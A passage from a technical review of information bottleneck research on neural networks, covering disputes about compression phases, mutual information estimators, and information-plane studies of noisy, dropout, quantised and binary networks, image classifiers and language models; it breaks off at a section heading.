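Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied on OpenReview, where ICLR publishes its reviews, that Saxe and colleagues had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. The objection has some force against the ReLU plots, which depend on one set of bins throughout training, but much less against the other experiments. In the linear networks, the mutual information can be calculated exactly once the noise is assumed. The comparison of training methods used the same measurement with and without gradient noise, and found compression in tanh networks both times.

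In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv listed studies that had found compression without tanh. One found it in a convolutional ReLU network on MNIST. Another found it with both ReLU and linear activations, on MNIST and on the 2017 task, and related it to geometric clustering. The second finding contradicts the idea that only saturation can make an estimate fall. It is also close to the view in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) that the binned estimate measures clustering.

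The thesis also cites a result by Li and Yuan as confirmation of the two phases. They showed that SGD first searches and then converges in certain shallow networks with residual connections. Saxe and colleagues do not dispute such phases and cite similar descriptions of gradient descent themselves. They argue that because these phases are so common, they need not be related to compression.

Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018) made the most direct challenge about estimation in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*. Their estimator, EDGE, uses random hash functions that tend to put nearby vectors in the same bucket, counts how often buckets for the two variables occur together, and combines several estimates to reduce bias. Its running time grows linearly with the number of samples. Using EDGE, they found both fitting and compression on MNIST, in fully connected and convolutional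 networks, and with ReLU as well as tanh.

Noshad and colleagues proved that the estimator's mean squared error can shrink in proportion to 1/N, but the proof requires a smooth probability density. In a deterministic network, the pair (X,T) has no such density because X determines T. The guarantee therefore does not apply, and the result still depends on the size of the buckets. The study does demonstrate that a reasonable measurement can show compression in a ReLU network, which rules out the claim that ReLU networks never compress. In the discussion of their journal version, Saxe and colleagues write only that ReLU networks "do not always compress".

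### Letting the bins follow the activations

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) examined the problem of bins that stay fixed while activations grow. They found that in a ReLU network on the 2017 task, the largest activation could differ by a factor of a hundred between layers and epochs. If one range of bins covers them all, every activation in some layers falls into the lowest bin at some epochs.

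Their solution was to choose new bins for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. They adapted the kernel estimator as well, by scaling the variance of the assumed noise with the largest activation in the layer. (Squared distances grow a hundredfold when activations grow tenfold, so scaling the variance by the maximum itself, as the paper describes it, only partly removes the effect of size.)

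In the one-neuron model, the activations for different inputs are all distinct at w = 0.05 and w = 1, so 30 equal-count bins give log₂ 30 = 4.91 bits at both weights, and the initial rise disappears. At w = 100, 64-bit arithmetic rounds about 85% of the activations to exactly 1 or −1. Bins cannot separate equal values, so the estimate falls. The estimate therefore does not depend on how spread out a single neuron's activations are, but strong saturation still lowers it. In layers with several neurons, the estimate also falls when the neurons start to vary together, because fewer combinations of bins then occur.

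Chelombiev and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, using 50 random initialisations for each activation function. For one ReLU network, the fixed estimators showed hardly any compression in the hidden layers, while both adaptive estimators showed clear compression in some of them. Other ReLU networks differed only in their initial weights, but some compressed first and fitted afterwards, some only fitted, and some had hidden layers that barely moved in the information plane. These movements mostly cancelled out when the researchers averaged over the 50 networks.

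They tried six other activation functions that do not flatten on both sides. Three of them produced compression on average, though less than tanh did: ELU and Swish, which are smooth relatives of ReLU, and softplus shifted down to pass through zero. The shifted and ordinary softplus behaved differently, although they differ only by a constant. Adding a constant to every activation does not change which values share an equal-count bin, so the difference in behavior must have arisen in training.

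Weight decay (L2 regularisation), which adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss, had the clearest effect. With this penalty on the hidden layers, ReLU networks compressed late in training, even in the average over 50 initialisations. The effect was already visible with the smallest penalty tested. Larger penalties moved all the layers towards a single point in the plane.

The estimate can fall because weights grow, as in tanh networks, or because weight decay limits their growth. Geiger suggests that weight decay may switch off many ReLU neurons. A neuron that outputs zero for every input carries no information, so the layer could really lose information if the remaining neurons no longer distinguish all the inputs.

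The networks with weight decay also avoided overfitting, and their test accuracy kept improving. Chelombiev and colleagues suggest that compression may be how a network avoids overfitting. The experiment cannot establish this, because weight decay limits the weights directly and could separately improve accuracy and cause compression.

Their comparison across initialisations gives the suggestion little support. They scored each layer by how far its estimate of I(X;T) ended below its maximum, as a fraction of that maximum, so a layer that peaks at 10 bits and finishes at 8 scores 0.2. The average score did not correlate significantly with accuracy, and neither did the average for each activation function with the output layer excluded. Only compression in the output layer correlated with accuracy. Geiger finds this plausible because a classifier that becomes more confident produces fewer distinct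 patterns of output probabilities.

Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive their estimators rigorously, that their compression score is ad hoc, and that their networks were much smaller than those used in practice.

### Calculating entropies for wide layers

Most of these experiments used very narrow layers, since binned and kernel estimates for wide layers tend to reach their maximum possible value. Gabrié and colleagues (2018) derived a formula for a layer's entropy using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for calculating averages over large random systems. The formula applies to layers that have very many neurons and whose weights satisfy certain assumptions about randomness.

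The replica method is not rigorous in general, but a reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, noted that it includes a rigorous proof for two-layer networks and that the formula agreed well with exact results for deep linear networks. The formula therefore offers a check for networks too large for counting patterns of bins.

Geiger's table lists the compression results of Gabrié and colleagues as inconsistent for both ReLU and a piecewise-linear version of tanh, and as evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation. So the disagreement is not just a side effect of tiny layers and crude estimates. The method is limited by its assumption about the weights. Ordinary training can create structure that a random matrix lacks, and the formula then no longer describes the trained network.

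### Which claims survive as general laws

Deep networks trained with SGD do not always go through a fitting phase and then a compression phase. Saxe and colleagues found networks that learned well without a fall in the estimate of I(X;T). Chelombiev and colleagues found the same, using estimators designed to be more sensitive to compression in ReLU networks. The order of the phases can also vary. It remains unclear how common compression is under a given estimator, and in networks larger than those tested.

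Gradient noise is not required for compression, since tanh networks compress even when every update uses all the training data. The diffusion argument also has a logical gap that no experiment could close. Gradient noise might still strengthen compression that has another cause.

The evidence on generalisation is less complete. Compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, at least when compression is measured by binning or by assuming noise. Testing the weaker claim that compression improves generalisation in some networks would require an experiment that changes compression and nothing else that affects the test error. Weight decay and changes of activation function do not meet this condition.

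None of these experiments tested whether trained layers reach the information bottleneck optimum. The linear networks could have been used for this test, because the information curve is known for Gaussian variables. Saxe and colleagues mentioned this possibility but did not make the comparison.

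## Networks in which the mutual information is finite

In most of the experiments so far, researchers got a finite I(X;T) by assuming noise or binning the activations in their analysis, though the network itself had no noise or bins. They can instead build noise or rounding into the network, so that each layer computes with the noisy or rounded activations of the layer before it. I(X;T) is then finite, depends on the weights and can change during training.

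In the linear neuron from the discussion of estimators, the noise existed only in the calculation, so shrinking the activation and enlarging the next weight lowered the calculated information without changing the network's output. If the neuron itself emits the noise, making the next weight ten times larger amplifies the noise too. The next neuron then receives X with noise of variance 10 instead of 0.1, which leaves it with only 0.07 bits of information about the input. Because the noise passes through the network, the data processing inequality also holds from layer to layer.

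### Gaussian noise in every hidden layer

Goldfeld and colleagues built networks of this kind by adding independent Gaussian noise to every hidden neuron:

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_ℓ₋₁) + Z_ℓ

Here f_ℓ is the ordinary computation of layer ℓ, and Z_ℓ is noise with standard deviation σ in each neuron. The output layer has no noise. The network trains with the noise, and I(X;T) describes the noisy network.

A noisy network is informative about ordinary ones only if it learns in much the same way. To check this, Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional tanh networks on MNIST from eight random initialisations at each noise level. On average, the networks misclassified 50 validation images without noise, 50 with σ at 0.05, 51 at 0.1, 86 at 0.2 and about 2,200 at 0.5. Networks trained with little noise also had activation vectors similar to those of the noiseless network. The noise was switched off for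 these tests, so they show that a little noise during training hardly affects what a network learns, but not how well the network performs with the noise on.

Even when I(X;T) is finite, it has to be estimated, because it has no simple formula once noise has passed through several nonlinear layers. The estimator works in four steps.

1. Run the inputs through the noisy network and record what the layer computes before it adds its own noise.
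2. Place a Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each recorded vector. The entropy of this mixture approximates the entropy of T.
3. Run a single input through the network many times with fresh noise, and build a second mixture from the results. Its entropy approximates the uncertainty about T that remains when one knows this input.
4. Average the result of step 3 over the inputs and subtract it from the result of step 2.

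The method needs no guess about the shape of the noise, because the researchers put the noise there themselves. For a layer of d neurons with activations between −1 and 1, and n samples at each stage, the expected error is at most

[8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/σ²)] / (4√n · ln 2) bits

where c is a constant. The error shrinks with the square root of n, but the first term grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that this is inherent in the problem, since every good estimator needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with d.

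Even for the small networks of the 2017 task, guaranteeing an error of about 1.2 bits would have taken 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. They warn in the appendix that estimates that agree with each other can still share a bias that no empirical test detects. The theorem therefore supports the method, but confidence in the accuracy of the published curves rests on the stability check.

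### Why the information falls

Goldfeld and colleagues use a single noisy tanh neuron with four equally likely inputs to explain why I(X;T) falls. The inputs −3, −1 and 1 belong to one class and the input 3 to the other. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Training increases the weight w from zero and sets the bias to about −2.3w, which places the steep part of tanh between the classes. The table shows how the neuron changes as w grows, with the bias kept at −2.3w.

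| Weight w | Activations for −3, −1, 1 and 3, before noise | Distinguishable groups | I(X;T) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.990, −0.929, −0.572, 0.336 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.000, −0.997, −0.862, 0.604 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | −1.000, −1.000, −1.000, 0.998 | 2 | 0.8 |

At w = 1, the activations for −3 and −1 differ by 0.003, far less than the noise, so the two inputs are nearly indistinguishable to the next layer. At w = 5, the activations for all three inputs of the first class have merged. The remaining 0.8 bits equal the entropy of the label, so the activation retains only the label information about the input. Without noise, I(X;T) would be 2 bits at every weight except zero.

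The result depends on the amount of noise. If σ is large enough, the three inputs of the first class overlap at every weight, and I(X;T) only rises as the two classes separate. The activations cluster in the same way, but there is no compression phase.

Goldfeld and colleagues then trained noisy versions of the 2017 network on its 12-bit task.

| Network | σ | Test accuracy | Activations | I(X;T) |
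|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.005 | 97% | Tight clusters | Rises, then falls |
| tanh, nearly orthonormal weights | 0.005 | 98% | No tight clusters | No fall after small early fluctuations |
| tanh | 0.01 | 97% | Clusters | Falls very slightly |
| Linear | 0.01 | 89% | Several clusters | Falls |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 96% | Clustered at zero, spread out above it | Almost no fall |

In the first network, the activations of the three-neuron layer initially moved apart. At around epoch 80, they began to cluster and I(X;T) started to fall. Later the tanh neurons saturated and pushed the activations into opposite corners of the cube of possible values, which lowered I(X;T) further.

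Goldfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on the second network by limiting the growth of its weights. After every gradient step, they moved the weights slightly towards an orthonormal matrix, in which the rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Most neurons then did not saturate, no tight clusters formed, and the compression disappeared.

With this kind of noise, moving activations closer together makes inputs harder to distinguish, which can be proved without experiments. The experiments show that training produces the clusters, and that the clusters consist mostly of inputs from the same class. In the first network, distances within classes became much smaller than distances between classes from the third layer onwards.

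The linear network shows that clustering does not require saturation. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a network of two leaky ReLU neurons, which do not saturate either, and chose its initial weights so that I(X;T) fell as the inputs of one class moved together. Activation functions that flatten on both sides do make clustering easier.

Without orthonormal weights, the test loss of the tanh network started to rise at about epoch 3,200, while its fourth and fifth layers were still compressing. When the weights were constrained to be orthonormal, the network did not compress, its test loss did not rise, and its final accuracy was slightly higher. The constraint affects more than clustering, so the comparison cannot show that compression did harm. But the constrained network is another example of one that generalises well without compressing, and here I(X;T) is a real property of the network.

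### What the noisy networks show about binning

In the same noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the binned activations, with bins ten times as wide as σ. Its values differed from the estimates of I(X;T), but the two curves rose and fell at similar times. This similarity in timing is their evidence that binned entropy measures clustering.

The correspondence fails in wide layers. In a deterministic convolutional network trained on MNIST, Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron, one for negative and one for positive activations. The binned entropy was still almost log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, in every layer at every epoch, because nearly every image had its own pattern of signs.

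Clusters were nevertheless forming. In the last hidden layer, the binned entropy of single neurons fell slowly over the 128 epochs, and the distances within classes separated from those between classes after just one epoch. For a wide layer, these distances are therefore a better test of clustering than the information plane.

### Dropout

Few practical networks add Gaussian noise to their activations, but many use dropout, which multiplies activations by random numbers during training. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) shows which kinds of dropout make I(X;T) finite for continuous inputs.

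Binary dropout, the most common kind of dropout, does not make I(X;T) finite. It switches neurons off at random and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a layer has ten neurons and each stays on with probability ½. On average, all ten stay on once in 1,024 passes, and in those passes the layer is an ordinary deterministic one with infinite information about the input. Averaging over all passes divides that information by 1,024, which still leaves it infinite. Not knowing which neurons are off reduces it by at most 10 bits, so I(X;T) remains infinite. Adilova and colleagues proved that for any random on/off pattern, I(X;T) is either infinite or, if the pattern always cuts the layer off from the input, zero. Like the original infinity theorem, this result holds for almost all weights and for activation functions such as tanh and leaky ReLU.

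Noise with a continuous distribution makes I(X;T) finite under some conditions. Gaussian dropout multiplies each activation by a random number with mean 1 and a fixed variance. Information dropout uses log-normal noise, whose size the network learns for each input. Because the noise is multiplied by the activation, it shrinks as the activation approaches zero. The theorem therefore requires the logarithm of the nonzero activations to have a finite average. ReLU networks satisfy this if the inputs lie in a bounded region and have a bounded probability density. By the data processing inequality, I(X;T) is also finite in all later layers if no connections bypass the noisy layer.

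Multiplicative noise, unlike added noise, scales with the activations. Dividing all the activations of a layer by ten also divides the noise by ten, so I(X;T) stays the same. Shifting the activations away from zero can lower I(X;T), because the noise grows while the gaps between activations stay the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of the activation, then 0.1 and 0.2 are easy to tell apart, but 10.1 and 10.2 are not. I(X;T) can therefore fall without the activations moving closer together.

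Adilova and colleagues estimated I(X;T) for three networks with Gaussian dropout:

- LeNet, an early type of convolutional network, which reached 99% accuracy on MNIST;
- a fully connected network, which reached 97% on MNIST;
- ResNet18, with an extra layer of 128 neurons before the output, which reached 94% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

All three networks showed clear compression with the new estimator and none with binning. In the fully connected network, very fine bins put every point at log₂ N, and coarser bins still showed no compression. The authors suggest that either this compression is not geometric or there were too few samples for binning to work, but they did not determine which.

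The accuracy of the new estimates is also uncertain. Like the method of Goldfeld and colleagues, the estimator approximates the distribution of T by a mixture of Gaussians, but Adilova and colleagues checked it on artificial data instead of proving a bound on its error. To save computation, the mixture uses only some of the inputs as centres, and inputs whose activations lie far from every centre raise the estimate. The estimates of I(X;T) were often orders of magnitude larger than those of I(T;Y), which cannot exceed 3.3 bits for ten classes. If these estimates are roughly right, even the compressed layers were far from minimal sufficient statistics.

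Information dropout adds a penalty on an upper bound on I(X;T) to the training loss, so a fall in this bound is partly a direct result of the training objective. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks compressed clearly with a weak penalty but hardly at all with a strong one. The strongest penalty also raised the test error by 5%. In a network with a quarter of the filters and a weak penalty, the bound rose throughout training. Adilova and colleagues suggest that compression becomes visible only if a layer first takes in enough information, and say that their results neither confirm nor refute the information bottleneck account.

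These measurements apply to networks with dropout switched on. Practitioners usually switch dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic again and I(X;T) infinite for continuous inputs.

### Activations with few possible values

Rounding the activations can also make I(X;T) finite. If each of d neurons can take only 2ᵏ values, the layer has at most 2^(kd) patterns, so I(X;T) is at most kd bits for any input distribution. The network remains deterministic, so I(X;T) equals the entropy of the patterns, which one can calculate by counting how often each pattern occurs.

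Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks in this way with quantisation-aware training, a method developed to make networks smaller and faster. After each layer, the network rounds every activation to one of 2ᵏ evenly spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest activation, and passes only the rounded values to the next layer. The gradients remain unrounded, because rounding would make them zero almost everywhere.

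The calculation resembles binning with 2ᵏ bins, except that differences within a bin are unavailable to the next layer. The grid also scales with the layer's activations, so rescaling a whole layer does not change I(X;T).

On the 12-bit task, Lorenzen and colleagues ran all 4,096 inputs through the network, so their calculation has no sampling error. They trained each 8-bit network 50 times. The results for the hidden layers depended on the activation function and the number of bits.

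| Bits per activation | tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | More layers can be told apart, and the plot resembles the 2017 one | The plot resembles that of Saxe and colleagues, without compression |
| 8 | Compression only in the last hidden layer; I(X;T) nearly constant in earlier ones | No compression phase; a slight late rise in the last hidden layer |
| 32 | Almost no loss of information between layers | Almost no loss of information between layers |

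At 8 bits, the output layer went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase with both tanh and ReLU. Compression can therefore be a real loss of information in a deterministic network with coarse activations. The difference between tanh and ReLU also remains when there is no estimation error.

The 4-bit networks compute with 16 levels per neuron, which is somewhat coarser than the 30 bins of the 2017 experiment, and they were slightly less accurate than unrounded networks. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude from this that the bins used for the original plots hid information that the unrounded networks used.

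They also trained 8-bit networks for 1,000 epochs on shuffled labels before switching to the correct labels. During the first stage, I(X;T) rose in every layer where they could see a change. In the hidden layers, information about the correct labels, I(T;Y), rose as well, although the network had never seen those labels and its accuracy did not improve. The layers had become better at separating the inputs, and anything that separates the inputs also carries information about their labels. A hidden layer's I(T;Y) can therefore rise without the network learning the task, even when the values are exact.

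For MNIST, Lorenzen and colleagues had to make the network very narrow to see any movement in the information plane. A network with hidden layers of 16, 8, 4 and 2 ReLU neurons showed a clear fitting phase and small compression phases at around epoch 1,500, but its accuracy was only about 90%. A network with four layers of ten neurons and a small convolutional network both reached around 95% or more. In both, I(X;T) was at its maximum in all the hidden layers throughout training, which means that eight-bit rounding had removed almost no information about which image was the input.

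### Binary neurons and the number of samples

Binary neurons are the coarsest case, with only two possible outputs. Raj, Nayak and Kalyani (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics of Binary Neural Networks via Information Bottleneck*, trained networks with binary activations and weights. They found no separate compression phase on the 12-bit task but strong compression on MNIST, starting in the first epochs. They concluded that binary networks fit and compress at the same time.

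Nothnagel and Geiger dispute whether such measurements are reliable. In a binary network I(X;T) is finite, but on most tasks a researcher has only a sample of the possible inputs. The usual method, the plug-in estimate, applies the binning estimator's entropy formula to patterns of binary outputs. A layer of ten binary neurons has 1,024 possible patterns, so 10,000 test images provide about ten examples per pattern. A layer of twenty has about a million. If it spreads its possible inputs over most of them, nearly every test image has its own pattern, and the estimate is close to log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits even if the true value is 20 bits.

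Nothnagel and Geiger take their limit from a theorem about the plug-in estimate. For k possible patterns, its error is larger than it needs to be unless the number of samples is at least of the order of

k² / (log₂ k)²

This is about 10,500 samples for ten neurons and about 35,000 for eleven. The roughly 800 held-out patterns of the 12-bit task are enough for seven neurons.

This limit is cautious. If a layer uses all its k patterns equally often, the plug-in estimate from N samples is too low by roughly k/(2N ln 2) bits. With 10,000 samples, the error is only 0.07 bits for ten neurons and about 0.3 bits for twelve, but it grows quickly with width. In a test with 1,000 samples of independent random bits, the estimate started to fall short at seven or eight bits and levelled off at log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, while the true entropy kept rising.

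By this standard, the MNIST results of Raj and colleagues are unreliable, because layers with 20 neurons have far too many possible patterns for 60,000 images. Nothnagel and Geiger make the same objection to the 8-bit networks of Lorenzen and colleagues, in which a layer with eight neurons has about 10¹⁹ possible patterns and would need about 10³⁵ samples. They acknowledge that a layer may use far fewer patterns than it could, but nobody knows in advance whether it does, and early estimates near log₂ N suggest that it does not.

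The objection is valid for MNIST if the goal is to know I(X;T) for handwritten digits in general. It does not affect the 12-bit results of Lorenzen and colleagues, because those 4,096 inputs are the entire population.

### 375 binary networks

With these limits in mind, Nothnagel and Geiger trained 125 different binary setups three times each. They used the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (greyscale images of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The fully connected hidden layers had binary activations, but the weights kept full precision. Many setups differed only in the strength of weight decay. The analysis covers only narrow layers, with ten neurons or fewer, and uses held-out data. (On the 12-bit task, they could have avoided the sampling problem for I(X;T) by running all 4,096 patterns.)

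Their compression factor is the fall from a layer's highest I(X;T) to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. It is much like the score that Chelombiev and colleagues used. The factor was at least 25% in most experiments.

In one MNIST network with 96.8% accuracy, I(X;T) for the last hidden layer ended only slightly above log₂ 10 bits, so the images of each digit had probably collapsed to roughly one pattern. But the factor counts any fall from the maximum, whenever it happens. In all three networks whose paths the paper shows, the maximum came at the first epoch, when the weights were still almost random. In a CIFAR-10 network with 53.3% accuracy, I(X;T) fell before I(T;Y) had risen much, the reverse of the order claimed in 2017. In a FashionMNIST network, I(X;T) rose again towards the end, but the factor was still positive. These results show that binary layers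 often end up with less information than they started with, but not that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase.

Nothnagel and Geiger then compared I(X;T) at the end of training with accuracy on held-out data, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if accuracy always rises with I(X;T) across networks, and −1 if it always falls. A positive value therefore means that networks with more compressed representations tended to be less accurate, and a negative value means the opposite. The table gives the correlations for the last hidden layer on the image datasets.

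| Architecture | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, first layer of 1,024 neurons | −0.76 | −0.36 | |
| LeNet5 | −0.57 | −0.29* | −0.64 |
| Small LeNet5 | | | −0.26* |
| LeNet5 with varying layer widths | | | 0.49 |
| Small fully connected | 0.38 | 0.77 | |
| Bottleneck (one layer of 2 to 10 neurons) | 0.68 | 0.86 | |
| Hourglass (narrows, then widens again) | 0.78 | 0.60 | |

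*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

On the 12-bit task, all four hidden layers had positive correlations, between 0.50 and 0.60, although two were too wide for reliable estimates. Across all layers tested, 12 of the significant correlations were positive and 4 were negative, with values from −0.76 to 0.86. If compression generally improved accuracy on new data, most of them should have been negative.

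Some of the positive correlations arise because the bottleneck and hourglass networks include versions with a layer of only two neurons. Such a layer has four possible patterns and passes on at most 2 bits, too little to identify ten classes. This lowers both I(X;T) and accuracy, which produces a positive correlation regardless of what compression does in other networks. The narrow layer does not explain the results for the small fully connected networks or the 12-bit task, where the widths were fixed and weight decay varied. But weight decay can affect information and accuracy separately, so these correlations do not establish a cause either.

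Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can compress by losing irrelevant information or by losing information needed for the task, as in a network that underfits. I(X;T) falls in both cases. They found that even this distinction did not account for all the differences between their networks.

Their conclusions apply only to the narrowest layers of small binary networks. They expect better entropy estimators to extend the analysis to slightly wider layers, but know of no estimator that would give reliable values for contemporary networks on the usual datasets.

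## Measurements on image classifiers and language models

Image classifiers and language models have layers of hundreds or thousands of real-valued neurons, but Nothnagel and Geiger could get reliable values only for layers of about ten binary neurons. Researchers who draw information planes for larger networks therefore calculate something other than the true I(X;T), and what a plot means depends on what they calculated.

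### Every layer of VGG-16

In 2019, Wickstrøm and colleagues plotted all the layers of VGG-16 in the information plane while it trained on CIFAR-10. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, one per filter. An earlier version of the matrix-based method filled in a table of similarities between images for each map, then multiplied the tables entry by entry. With N images, no entry exceeds 1/N, so with 100 images and 200 filters the products are at most 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero. Their method uses a "tensor kernel", which treats the whole stack as one long vector and fills in a single table. In exact arithmetic, the two methods agree if all the maps share a kernel width.

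On the training images, several layers went through a fitting phase and then a compression phase. On the test images, the fitting phase was still clear, but only the output layer compressed. The network classified nearly 100% of the training images and about 90% of the test images correctly. Each plot averages only two training runs.

Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that compression may be related to overfitting. They also looked at early stopping, which ends training once accuracy on validation data has not improved for a set number of steps. In a small fully connected network on MNIST, a limit of five steps would have ended training before several layers compressed, while higher limits allowed some compression before the stop. This timing shows that a network can finish learning what is useful for new data before most of the compression happens, but not that compression does harm.

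Not every network showed both phases. In a small convolutional network on MNIST, most hidden layers had no visible fitting phase and hardly moved in the information plane. Wickstrøm and colleagues think these layers may have extracted the necessary information within a few training steps.

### The output layer alone

In *Utilizing Information Bottleneck to Evaluate the Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cheng, Lian et al. (2019) did not analyze hidden layers. They argued that in a wide layer nearly every image has its own pattern of bins, so I(X;T) hardly changes during training. Goldfeld et al. and Lorenzen et al. had the same problem in convolutional networks, where their estimates stayed close to log₂ N.

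Wickstrøm and colleagues replied that this does not happen with their estimator. They are right, but the reason is the kernel width, which can be 0.1 to 10 times the average distance between activation vectors. Suppose a batch contains 100 images whose activation vectors are all equally far apart, as is roughly the case in many high-dimensional datasets. The layer's estimated entropy falls from 6.6 bits, the maximum, at the smallest width to 5.1 bits when the width equals the distance and 0.1 bits at the largest width, even though the activations are the same. The VGG-16 plots therefore show how closely the images' activation vectors cluster relative to a width that the labels helped to choose.

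For the output layer, Cheng and colleagues converted the network's scores into class probabilities and sorted each probability into one of ten bins. A fall in the resulting information estimate mainly reflects the classifier's growing confidence, which leaves fewer distinct patterns of binned probabilities, and is weak evidence of what the hidden layers retain.

All of Cheng and colleagues' MNIST networks went through both phases. On the harder CIFAR-10, the shallowest networks showed no compression phase, and I(T;Y) fell during compression in two deeper fully connected networks. Cheng and colleagues proposed choosing between architectures early in training by comparing the slopes of their paths at the start of compression. They cautioned that the slope can change later, as it did for a ResNet. They also compared a ResNet trained from scratch with one pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger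 image collection. The pretrained network started higher on both axes and began compressing sooner, but both ended at the same point.

To test whether low I(X;T) goes with accuracy, they looked for pairs of moments in training, A and B, where the network had less label information at A but was more accurate. I(X;T) was also lower at A in more than 50% of these pairs in every setting they tested, and the share grew with the number of convolutional layers. But 50% is the wrong benchmark, because I(X;T) and label information rise together while a network is fitting. A moment with less label information will therefore usually have lower I(X;T) too, whatever the accuracy.

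### Compressing the data before estimating

In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) tried to make the estimation problem smaller. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, but earlier research found that the images vary in only about 12 or 13 independent ways. A short code that captured all this variation would have the same mutual information with other variables as the image, and would be far easier to handle. Their procedure has five steps.

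1. Apply Gaussian dropout with a small variance after each layer, which keeps I(X;T) finite.
2. Train an autoencoder on the images. It consists of one network that reduces an image to a few numbers (here four) and another that reconstructs the image from them. Keep the four numbers as the image's code.
3. At each epoch, record the activations of each layer and reduce them to four numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the activations vary most.
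4. Estimate I(X;T) by adding the entropies of the image codes and the layer codes and subtracting the entropy of the two together. A weighted nearest-neighbour method estimates each entropy.
5. Estimate I(T;Y) by subtracting the average entropy of the layer codes within each class from their overall entropy.

Butakov and colleagues prove that the mutual information does not change if the codes are lossless, meaning that a smooth function can recover the original exactly. If the codes are lossy, all of the information can be lost, however much there was, even with the linear code that has the smallest reconstruction error. For example, suppose one neuron in a layer varies widely but is independent of the label, while a second outputs −1 for one class and 1 for the other. Reducing the pair to one number with PCA keeps the first neuron and drops the second, so the label information falls from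 1 bit to 0.

A further result covers data that consist of a clean part S and some extra variation Z. If S can be recovered exactly from the code C, then

I(S;Y) ≤ I(C;Y) ≤ I(S;Y) + h(Z) − h(Z|S,Y)

where h is the entropy of a continuous variable. If Z is noise that is independent of S and Y, the last two terms cancel, and the code has exactly as much information about Y as the clean part does. To use the bound on a real layer, however, one has to know how Z is related to the rest, and whether the code really preserves S.

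To check the method against known values, Butakov and colleagues also drew pairs of Gaussian vectors with a chosen mutual information and turned each vector into an image of a rectangle or a smooth blob, using mappings that preserve the information. The images had 16 × 16 or 32 × 32 pixels, and each test used 5,000 samples. After compression by autoencoders, the weighted nearest-neighbour method came closest to the true values. Without compression, all four classical estimators they tested failed completely. These conditions are favourable because two or four numbers fully describe each test image, which is not true of handwritten digits.

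Butakov and colleagues then analysed a small network with three convolutional layers, one fully connected hidden layer and about 7,300 parameters. It used leaky ReLU and was trained on MNIST. Its layers seemed to alternate between fitting and compression, and the number of phases varied between layers. They found no clear large-scale compression phase. The first change to compression came when the training loss began to fall faster, whereas in the 2017 experiment it came after most of the fitting was over. They say that the link between phases and the loss needs more evidence.

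The plot shows an estimate of the mutual information between four-number codes for the images and activations in a slightly noisy network. By the data processing inequality, the codes cannot share more information than the images and activations do, so an accurate estimate gives a lower bound on I(X;T). If training shifts information about the image out of the four leading directions, the plot will show compression even though the layer has lost no information and I(X;T) has not changed. A layer could also discard fine detail that the codes never contained, and the plot would not change.

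*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach on language models. Mutual information estimates between the models' full internal vectors vary too much, so it replaces the vectors with learned discrete codes and counts how often the codes occur together. This gives mutual information between coarse descriptions of different parts of a model, not between a layer and its input or label.

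### An information plane for language models

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive information-plane study of language models covered here. A language model divides text into tokens (words or parts of words) and learns to predict the next one. At every position in the text, each layer produces a vector that depends on the current token and all the tokens before it. Conklin and colleagues define the three variables as follows.

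- X is the current token, either alone or together with one, two or three tokens before it.
- Y is the same number of tokens after the current one. It can be longer than the next token because the model also uses the vector at this position for later predictions, so those predictions influence how the vector develops in training.
- T is the vector at the current position. The information is averaged over all layers, so each model has a single point at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from one moment in training.

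They use short token sequences because most long ones occur only once, which makes it impossible to estimate how T varies for a given context.

Ordinary binning would need too much memory for models of this size, so the study uses a "soft entropy" estimator.

1. Scale every vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random reference directions and compute the cosine of the angle between the vector and each of them.
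3. Convert the cosines into 100 positive weights that add up to 1, with closer directions getting more weight. A temperature setting controls how quickly the weight falls off and adjusts for the number of neurons in a layer.
4. Average the weights over all positions in the text and compute the entropy of the result. Divide it by log₂ 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat step 4 for each value of X separately, and subtract the average of these entropies, weighted by how often each value occurs.

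The result is a smoothed substitute for I(X;T), much like the assumed noise in earlier studies. It would be an exact mutual information if the network replaced each vector with one randomly chosen reference direction, which it does not do. The smoothing removes much of the information about the input. For single tokens, the highest value among the fully trained models was 0.15, or about 1 bit. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits, and a language model starts by looking up a separate vector for each token.

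### Paths and model sizes

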